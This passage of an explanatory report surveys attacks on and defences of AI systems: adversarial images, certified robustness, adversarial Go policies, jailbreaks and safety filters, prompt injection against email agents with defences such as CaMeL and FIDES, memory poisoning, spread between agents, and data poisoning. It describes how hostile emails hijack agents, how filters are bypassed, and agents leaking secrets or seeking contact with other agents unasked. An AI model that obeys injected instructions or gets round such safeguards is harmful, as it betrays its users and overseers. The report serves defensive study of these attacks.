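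The researchers then looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify them. The team judged 727 to be invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had produced what looked like a different animal or vehicle, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. An attack on an undefended network usually adds what looks like faint noise, but an attack on a robust network apparently has to start changing what the picture shows.

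Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.5% to 96.5%. Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the estimate assumes that people would get all the other pictures right. But the result suggests that part of the network's original 26% error rate is due to a fault in the test. The test limits pixel changes on the assumption that a person would still see the same thing, which does not always hold for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels at the usual limit.

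### The cost in accuracy

Papers on robust models rarely report how much ordinary accuracy the models lose. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated the loss for 186 models from the leaderboard. Compared with an undefended model of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. Compared with the best undefended model of any design, the average losses were 12.0, 29.5 and 17.9 points.

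The second comparison overstates how much accuracy a model loses by being made robust, because the best undefended models also have better designs and sometimes far more training data. Even the first comparison is approximate for CIFAR, where about three in five of the models have no exact counterpart. The loss has also shrunk at the top of the leaderboard. The record CIFAR-10 model is only 1.1 points less accurate than the leaderboard's undefended one, although it needed hundreds of millions of extra images.

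Adversarial training protects a model mainly against the kinds of changes used in training. In a small demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary model classified 74% of pictures correctly in heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22% and 39% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of natural corruption, but a model that resists tiny hostile changes can still do worse than an ordinary one in bad weather.

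### Guarantees from random noise

The robust accuracies given so far are all upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. A certified defence gives a lower limit that no attack can break. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved a method that works with any classifier, however large. The method makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and takes the majority answer.

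The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. Suppose the classifier $f$ gives the top answer on a share $p$ of noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. The majority answer then can't change for any perturbation whose straight-line length is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies.

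To see why, note that a perturbation $\delta$ only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap heavily if $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, so the share of copies getting the top answer can't fall far. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible classifier, which turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that one, the share falls from $p$ to

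$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

and setting this equal to one half gives the formula for $R$. If nothing more is known about the classifier than $p$, no larger radius is possible.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, then $R = 0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. A perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the majority from 90% to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 can reduce it to an even split. A standard colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads the 0.64 evenly over them, each changes by $0.64/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 0.0017, which is less than half a brightness step. The added noise has a typical length of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius.

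The attacker may also concentrate the change in fewer values. A perturbation of length 1 could change a single value by the full 255 steps, or a thousand values by about 8 each. The guarantee covers all of these choices, but the leaderboard tests allow much larger perturbations. On ImageNet, they allow every value to change by 4 steps, which can add up to a length of about 6.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from samples and allows for error, which limits the radius. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, this shows with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is above 0.9993. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius then can't exceed 1.6, however robust the classifier is. More noise raises this limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

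### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Cohen and colleagues proved that, for 37% of ImageNet test pictures, their model would classify the picture correctly after any change with a Euclidean length of up to 1. Their method adds random noise to the picture. Later systems do better by having an image-generating model remove the noise before the classifier sees the picture.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the amount of noise vary from picture to picture. One smoothed model chooses the noise level and a second classifies the picture. The guarantee holds as long as the chosen noise level stays the same throughout the certified region, so the method certifies both steps and reports the smaller radius. On ImageNet, it beat the best earlier variable-noise method at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. An older method with fixed noise of 0.5, also included in the paper's results,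 did better at all three radii but certified nothing at radius 2, where the new method certified 17%. The new method's advantage is therefore that one system covers both small and large radii.

Another family of methods needs no noise. If a network's output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input, $K$ is a Lipschitz constant of the network. If the sign of a score $f(x)$ decides between two classes, no perturbation shorter than $|f(x)|/K$ can change the answer. According to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), this certificate holds with certainty and requires only one run of the network.

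It is hard to keep $K$ small without severely limiting what the network can do. The constants of successive layers multiply, so the bound for a deep network is usually far too large to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds layers from operations that preserve distances exactly, such as rotations, which keeps $K$ at 1. Its network was still improving at 2 billion weights, whereas earlier networks of this type stopped improving as they grew, at sizes below about 100 million.

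The methods compare as follows on ImageNet at radius 1:

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing with noise removal, fixed noise | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| Smoothing with variable noise, Sun and colleagues | 74.0% | 48.0% |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues do better at a radius of 0.14, certifying 41.2% of ImageNet and 81.7% of CIFAR-10. Smoothing does much better at the larger radius but has to run the classifier thousands of times. Sun and colleagues found that certifying a single CIFAR-10 picture took 14 seconds with fixed noise and 23 seconds with their own method, which is too slow for a car approaching a road sign.

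### Go programs that lose to weak players

An attacker can also target a policy, a model that chooses actions. The best-studied case is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

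Amateurs can beat the attacking program at Go. It leads KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and used it to beat a top program without computer help. The perturbation here is a strategy made up entirely of legal moves.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, training a new attacker against each:

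| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers add positions from the known attack to its training | 91% |
| Researchers alternate between training an attacker and retraining KataGo, for several rounds | 81% |
| Researchers replace the network with one of a different design, a vision transformer | 78% |

The defences partly worked against known attacks. The new attackers mostly won with further variations on the ring, so KataGo had learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea. The third result also makes it unlikely that the flaw comes from one type of network.

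In Go, the search for attacks to train against seems to have failed, although the game ought to be a favourable case. The rules are exact, the winner is never in dispute, and the program learns by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat it. For images, a few steps along the gradient find an input close to the worst case. The space of possible strategies in Go is so much larger that several rounds of attack and retraining left most of it unexplored.

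Robots face both kinds of attack, since they see through cameras and act over many steps. Newer ones often use a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces movements. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), Wang, Han and colleagues placed a small coloured patch in the camera's view and reduced success on some simulated tasks to zero. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (2025), Jones, Robey and colleagues instead altered the written instruction, and found that a single alteration at the start of a task could make the models they tested produce almost any movement, often for many steps. Refusal training can't easily be applied to robots, because an instruction like "move the arm left" is harmful only in certain places.

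### Models that read pictures

Chatbots that accept pictures share the weaknesses of image classifiers. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures slightly so that a chatbot would see something different from what a person sees. Without access to the chatbots' weights, they computed the changes on public models that match pictures with captions, using a technique about ten years old. The altered pictures also misled commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make six such systems misidentify people or miss sexual content, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100%.

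In one example, a user shows a chatbot a picture of a medicine and asks whether it is safe during pregnancy. An attacker has made the chatbot see a different product, so it says yes, although the medicine can harm a fetus. The chatbot has followed its training about honesty and safety, which is why Zhang and colleagues consider refusal training irrelevant to this attack. The attack is limited because the attacker controls only what the chatbot sees. For example, a chatbot with access to the news won't say that a living person has died just because the attacker made it see the wrong face.

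An attacker can usually test a picture privately before posting it, so the real risk may be higher than the measured rates. The obvious remedy, adversarial training on the scale of the CIFAR-10 record, would probably be much harder for a chatbot. The record model needed hundreds of millions of extra examples for 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and a chatbot has to handle large pictures of anything.

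### Refusal training

To make a language model refuse harmful requests, developers fine-tune it on examples of such requests paired with refusals, then reward it for refusing in later rounds of training. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse but doesn't remove the knowledge it would need to comply.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that, in the models they studied, the tendency to refuse harmful requests was mostly limited to the first few words of the answer. If an answer began as if to comply, the model usually went on to comply. They added training examples in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal, which made several kinds of jailbreak less effective. More elaborate training methods have not reliably stopped determined attackers. Circuit Breakers, for example, failed every time when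 Nasr and colleagues tested it with attacks adapted to the defence.

In adversarial training for text, the search for inputs that make the model fail is much weaker, so developers mostly train on known jailbreaks. That leaves them in much the same position as KataGo's developers, whose Go program was trained against known attacks but still lost to new ones.

### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter is a separate model that reads the user's message, the answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. The developers list which kinds of content are permitted, such as recipes for mustard, and which are forbidden, such as recipes for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to generate many training examples for the filters, including translations and rewordings in the style of known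 jailbreaks. The output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through.

People offered a reward spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's filters, and none found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But that version refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic reported that a later version cut the share of successful attacks in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%. This version raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

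Harmful requests are rare, so an increase of 0.38 points mostly affects harmless conversations. Suppose that 10 out of a million conversations seek help with a weapon. The filters would stop about 3,800 extra conversations, and at least 3,790 of those would be harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 in a million, for a newer system. That system runs a filter that needs little compute on all traffic and sends only suspicious conversations to one that needs more. The trade-off remains, and Anthropic expected more wrong refusals in coding work when it tightened the filters on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

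The UK AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards of many leading models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it reported universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but said that finding them was taking more effort. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from one model, and more than 7 hours to get it from another released six months later.

Automation may bring the effort down again. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, built a program that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's filters. The only feedback it used was whether each attempt had been blocked. The search triggers the filter a great many times before it succeeds, so a company has a good chance of noticing it by watching for accounts with many blocked attempts, but will miss it if it judges each conversation separately.

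### Could a filter ever be complete?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient filter can catch every harmful prompt. The proof depends on the filter doing less computing than the model it protects. This is normally the case, because a filter as large as the model would roughly double the computing needed for every answer.

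The main ingredient is a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of work. In the classic version, the key is

$$2^{2^{T}} \bmod N,$$

where $N$ is the product of two large secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can compute the key quickly. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to start from 2 and square the result $T$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

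Suppose an attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle, with $T$ set so that the model has time to open it and the filter doesn't. The locked message looks like random digits to the filter. Because a filter could block random digits, the attacker in the proof also hides them, using them to choose among the many ways to word an innocent question. A filter that could reliably tell the result from any other innocent question would also have broken the puzzle. A second theorem describes a setting in which filtering the model's answers is just as hard.

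The proof requires time-lock puzzles to exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also requires the filter to have less time than the model, and the model to recover the hidden digits, open the puzzle and act on what it finds. The theorem shows that some models would do this, but not that any particular chatbot does. A developer could also train a model to refuse requests that arrive this way.

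The theorem shows that no filter can catch every attack, but it doesn't show how many attacks a filter can stop. Most people who want a forbidden answer will not build a cryptographic puzzle to get it, so a filter that stops the other methods still prevents a lot of harm.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues conclude more broadly that safety can't come from filters outside the model and has to be part of how the model itself reasons. The theorem supports this only for someone who needs a guarantee. It leaves room for defences that look inside the model, because a model that has solved the puzzle must represent the harmful request somewhere in its calculations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* already uses simple detectors that read the model's internal activations. They need almost no computation, but they are trained models too, and no proof shows that an attacker can't fool them.

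## Can an AI agent that reads untrusted text be protected?

No general-purpose agent yet reliably ignores instructions that attackers put in the untrusted text it reads. Developers have made these attacks much less likely to succeed, and some designs rule out certain kinds of harm. But the designs with the strongest guarantees fail at many of the tasks people want an agent for.

### A hostile email in the inbox

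Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of a worker who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and tells the assistant to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. An unprotected assistant would work like this:

1. The program around the model puts the user's request into the context, along with descriptions of a tool for reading email and a tool for sending it.
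2. The model asks to read the emails about the project.
3. The program fetches them and adds their text to the context, including the attacker's.
4. The program calls the model again to choose the next action.
5. The program carries out whatever the model asks for.

The attacker can take over the decision at step 4. If $q$ is the user's request, $e$ the emails and $M$ the model, the first action is $M(q)$ and the next is $M(q, e)$. The attacker wrote part of $e$, so they have some influence over every choice the model makes from then on.

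The harm depends on the assistant's permissions. If it can only display text, the worst result is a false or incomplete summary. If it can email anyone, it can leak the whole mailbox. If it can email only the manager, the outsider gets nothing, though the manager may receive something private.

An agent's vulnerability also depends on its task. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo. In one case, a user asked about the day's appointments, and a calendar entry told the agent to send a security code to a stranger. The model read the entry but only answered the user's question. None of the attacks on office tasks like this one succeeded, compared with 19% on banking tasks and 58% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. The banking and Slack tasks already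 required the agent to pay or post something, and the researchers think the agent carried out the attacker's action along with the user's. If so, asking an agent to summarise and send something is riskier than asking it only to summarise.

### Training a model to rank instructions

One defence is to train the model to rank instructions by where they come from. In an *instruction hierarchy*, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a document or email. The training examples contain conflicting instructions from different levels, and the model learns to follow the one from the higher level.

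StruQ and SecAlign are two well-known methods of this type. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, describe StruQ as splitting the context into a user query and external data, then fine-tuning the model to respond only to the query. SecAlign trains on pairs of answers. For a context $x$ that contains the hostile email, let $y^+$ be the summary the user wanted and $y^-$ an answer that obeys the attacker. Training reduces the loss

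$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability before this training, $\sigma(s)$ is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the wanted answer becomes more likely than it used to be, relative to the unwanted one. Training therefore makes obeying the email less probable, but it doesn't make it impossible.

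Models trained to resist injected instructions still sometimes follow them. Narisetty and colleagues summarise tests by another team in which known attacks succeeded 68% and 75% of the time, on two benchmarks, against a version of GPT-4o with an instruction hierarchy. Attacks optimised against each defence succeeded nearly every time against StruQ on one benchmark, and 88% and 46% of the time against SecAlign. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a later model of the same family.

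### Attack rates in 2025 and 2026

Developers have started to publish how often prompt injections succeed against their models. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are Anthropic's. Narisetty and colleagues report those for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat took those for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The last two figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

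| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 100 | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, constrained coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
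| GPT-5.6 Sol, coding, tools and computer use | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, coding, tools and computer use | 15 | 8.5% |

Attack success rates for Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 78.6%, so a single figure for a model means little without the setting and the number of attempts. The attempts on Opus 4.5 were not independent, since 100 independent attempts at 4.7% each would succeed at least once 99% of the time, and the measured rate was 63%. Presumably some test scenarios were much easier to attack than others.

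Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, supplied the 1,810 attacks used to compare GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. They were selected from its contests in early 2026, months before OpenAI released Astra in September. The comparison is fair evidence of progress against attacks that people wrote, but an attacker who studied Astra might do better.

On OpenAI's own test of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks that succeeded against the model fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI uses the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, for both training and this test, so some of the gain may be specific to GPT-Red's style of attack. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

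### Is the weakness inherent?

Many researchers think current models can't be made fully safe from prompt injection, because they have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Egor Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably creates that boundary. OpenAI has called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

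Failure rates can fall and still be too high for some agents. Suppose someone receives one hostile email a week, and each has the same independent chance of success as an attack in OpenAI's test. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is 86% at a failure rate of 3.77%, and 10% at a rate of 0.21%. A 10% risk may be acceptable for an assistant that only drafts replies, but it is much too high for one that can empty a bank account.

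Nobody has proved that training must leave some failures, and the 0% result for constrained coding suggests that agents may become very safe in narrow settings. But anyone who needs a guarantee has to get it from something other than the model's training.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to provide that guarantee by changing the program around the model. It uses two models. One sees the user's request but never the emails, and writes a complete plan as a short computer program:

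```
emails  = read_emails(about="the project")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these", emails)
send_message(to=manager, text=summary)
```

The other model, the reader, sees the emails but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan line by line. It records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a policy before every tool call.

In the inbox example, the hostile email reaches only the reader. The reader may well obey it, but can only return text, which the interpreter stores under the name `summary`. The plan contains no step that forwards a message to an outsider, and nothing in the emails can add one. The whole sequence of actions is now $M(q)$, which does not depend on $e$.

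The records matter when a plan uses a detail from an email. If the user asks the assistant to send the figures to whoever requested them, the recipient's address has to come from untrusted text, and an attacker could try to supply a different one. The interpreter has recorded where the address came from, so it can block the message or ask the user to approve it.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the same model, OpenAI's o3, without a defence. No attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

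The guarantee covers only actions, and it holds only if the interpreter works correctly and its policies and records are right. An attacker can still make the model that reads untrusted text write a false summary, which the CaMeL paper explicitly leaves out of scope. An attacker can also trick a user into pasting hostile text into the request, and the planning model will then treat it as trusted.

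CaMeL's designers also found two ways to leak information without sending it directly. Suppose a plan visits a website only if a private email mentions a merger. Whoever runs the website can learn about the merger from the visit, even though the site receives none of the email's text. The other leak comes from errors. An error that depends on private data can stop a program early, and an observer may notice which steps never ran. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the interpreter's use of a restricted form of Python, whose errors and flexible types make programs hard to analyse. It proposes a simpler language designed for security.

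Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) omits CaMeL from one of its two benchmark comparisons because a generic stand-in couldn't reproduce CaMeL's interpreter and benchmark-specific policies.

### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

CaMeL's main weakness is that it must plan before it reads. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn, a set of 60 shopping, software and everyday tasks in which an agent learns what to do as it goes. A checkout page may require it to log in first, or a website may email it a code. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models they reported in detail, and no attack succeeded.

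CaMeL's 0% completion rate on AgentDyn is partly due to the test's design, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that can't be completed by following a fixed plan. They also told agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, but CaMeL would normally ask when untrusted text had prompted a step. A real assistant would face a mixture of tasks, so its completion rate would probably fall between AgentDyn's 0% and AgentDojo's 77%.

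Other defences did better on AgentDyn, though none did well on both measures. The agents below used GPT-4o, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 53.4% | 9.0% |

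PIGuard, a filter, couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones, so it removed both. Meta-SecAlign had the best balance of usefulness and security, which is why Li and colleagues consider training the more practical approach. But they used AgentDojo's standard attack, which doesn't adapt to the defence, and Meta-SecAlign does far worse against attacks that adapt. The table is therefore better evidence about usefulness than about security.

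Progent and DRIFT are designed to keep some of CaMeL's strictness while allowing the plan to change. In Progent, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls, and ordinary software enforces the list. The model can update the list as the work goes on. On AgentDyn, which offers agents more tools, the model often chose the wrong permissions, and the errors built up until they blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT makes an initial plan, and a second component judges proposed departures from it.

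An attacker could try to exploit the updates. Narisetty and colleagues wrote injections that presented the attacker's action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping that Progent's language model would add it to the list. Progent had cut the standard attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the new attack did no better, at 2.6%. The researchers warn that the milder wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey, so the attack itself may have been weak. Progent also lowered the share of tasks completed from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

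### Letting one bit through

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, designed FIDES to handle tasks in which the agent must react to what it reads. Like CaMeL, it attaches labels to data and checks them with ordinary software. One label marks whether the data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. Anything made from several pieces of data gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one email and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

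FIDES doesn't need a complete plan at the start. Its main model chooses one step at a time, and the software hides any untrusted text from it by storing the text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. Suppose the user changes the inbox request to "if anyone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar". FIDES can proceed as follows:

1. The main model asks for the emails, and the software stores their text in a variable.
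2. An isolated model with no tools reads the text and answers whether it contains a meeting request. The software allows only "yes" or "no".
3. The main model looks at that answer.
4. If it is "yes", the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable, which the main model doesn't see.
5. The main model asks the calendar tool to create an event from that variable.

The attacker can influence the main model's decision by at most one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction such as "forward the top email". With eight permitted answers, the limit would be $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The attacker can still put a false meeting in the calendar. If the calendar tool emails invitations, the attacker may also choose who receives them, so the policy has to restrict the recipient field separately.

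Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent suffered 152 successful injections. FIDES without its policy checks suffered 21, and with them none. The checks also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but at a high cost in completed tasks, as these results without any attack show:

| Type of task | Tasks that depend on what the agent reads | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
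|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel. There, the policy let agents use many tools after reading untrusted text, and GPT-4o's mistakes with variables were a bigger problem than the policy's restrictions. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 16% more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks. Many of the remaining failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

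The security result depends on favourable labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every type of data field that an AgentDojo attack uses, so no attack could arrive through a field marked as trusted. In an office, someone has to decide whether a colleague's shared document counts as trusted, and an attacker will look for mistakes. The version they tested also lacked the yes-or-no restriction, which few AgentDojo tasks need, so the calendar example shows how the design would work but not how often it would help. Like CaMeL, FIDES doesn't stop an observer from learning something by seeing which tools the agent uses.

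### Asking the user

When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, most designs ask the user. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that lists when they must stop for approval, such as before some purchases. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the confirmation policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, that rate fell only from 6.8% to 4.3%, and the rate of data leaks barely changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

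These tests covered mistakes in general, not just prompt injection. If a model is instructed to request approval, an attacker who has misled it may also get it to skip that step. An interpreter that always requires approval prevents this, but the person reviewing the requests may start approving them without reading them after seeing dozens in a day.

### Memory

If the assistant keeps notes, the hostile email can succeed later. It can say that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the assistant may save this as a fact. When the user asks it to pay the supplier a month later, the email is no longer in the context, but the note is, and it doesn't look like an instruction. Forcepoint's August 2026 analysis of planted memories describes the same kind of delay. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026,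 and one of the four used poisoned memory.

Training a model to ignore instructions in emails helps little here, because the planted text is a false statement rather than an instruction. Labels can help if they last as long as the note does. In the formal model behind FIDES, anything a tool writes to storage gets a label at least as strict as the label on any data that influenced it. The note about the bank account would still be labeled untrusted a month later, and a policy could stop the payment. But Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted, so if a memory system saved the text without its label, the attacker's claim would be treated as trusted.

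Long tasks raise a similar problem. When the context fills up, many agents replace the older part with a summary, which may mix the user's instructions with an attacker's text or leave out a limit the user set. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) addresses this step and cites a proposal to tie each stored memory's authority to its origin. Strict origin labels make memory less useful, though, because much of what an assistant usefully remembers comes from other people's emails.

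### Spread between agents

An agent's output is often another agent's input. If a hijacked assistant writes to a colleague's assistant, the attacker's text arrives from a known address inside the company.

OpenAI tested how agents respond to instructions from other agents. Each agent had a web-browsing task but no internet connection. It could reach only a simulated message board, where posts urged it to reveal private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so 52% isn't a typical rate.

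Whether an attack spreads depends on more than that rate. Suppose each hijacked agent passes the message to $m$ others, and each of those obeys it with probability $p$. After $k$ rounds, the expected number of newly hijacked agents is

$$(mp)^k.$$

With $m = 5$ and $p = 0.52$, it is about 119 after five rounds. With $p = 0.1$, it is about 0.03, and the attack dies out. Real networks are less regular, but the calculation suggests that better training could stop an attack from spreading even if it can't protect every agent. Limiting how many others an agent may contact has the same effect.

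Isolation may be hard to maintain, because some agents look for others without being asked. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on very difficult hacking exercises, 43% included speculation about other agents and how to contact them, compared with under 4% for Astra. OpenAI has also noticed agents that work for the same user communicating with each other, and none of these tests measures that communication.

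### Which layer failed?

Claude Code sent out a developer's secret keys because the model followed hidden instructions and the product then let it use the network without approval. In OpenAI's message-board test, only the model failed, when GPT-5.6 Sol treated a stranger's posts as instructions. A design like CaMeL would have kept those posts away from the model that chooses actions.

Criminals now send emails much like the one in the inbox example. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that another company, Sublime Security, observed on 22 October. The emails carried fake invoices for about $88,000, mostly addressed to financial controllers,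 and offered a discount that was about to expire. They also contained instructions that an email agent would see but a person wouldn't.

These reports show that attackers are trying the method, not that an agent has paid. If an agent can make payments, a rule limiting it to accounts already in the company's records would block the fraud, even if the email hijacked the model. The rule doesn't help when the assistant only writes summaries, because a hijacked assistant could describe the invoice as genuine and urgent, and the controller might then pay it. CaMeL's interpreter wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant has taken no forbidden action. The company would still need the check it needed before it had an assistant, such as phoning the supplier on a number it already knows.

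## Can training be protected from poisoned data?

An attacker who can corrupt a model's training data may plant behaviour long before anyone uses the model, and keeping hostile emails away from the model later won't remove that behaviour. Developers can check where data comes from, filter it, and limit how much any part of it affects the trained model. One method for small classifiers has a proven guarantee, but nobody has a comparable one for a large language model trained on web text.

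### Why a few examples can be enough

Training lowers the total loss over all the examples, so whether a few bad ones among millions make a difference depends on how much ordinary data bears on the same point.

In the toy spam filter, an attacker needed 200 messages to make "meeting" count against an email, because 100 legitimate messages already contained the word. With a training set 100 times larger, the attacker would need 20,000. But a rare word such as "zymurgy" might appear in one spam message and no legitimate ones. If a spammer gets 40 harmless-looking messages containing it into the legitimate half of the training data, its weight becomes about ln(1/40), or −3.7. That cancels the 3.0 for "lottery", so any lottery advertisement that mentions zymurgy reaches the inbox. A training set 100 times larger wouldn't help if the word were still that rare, because the 40 planted messages would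 still be nearly all the filter's evidence about it.

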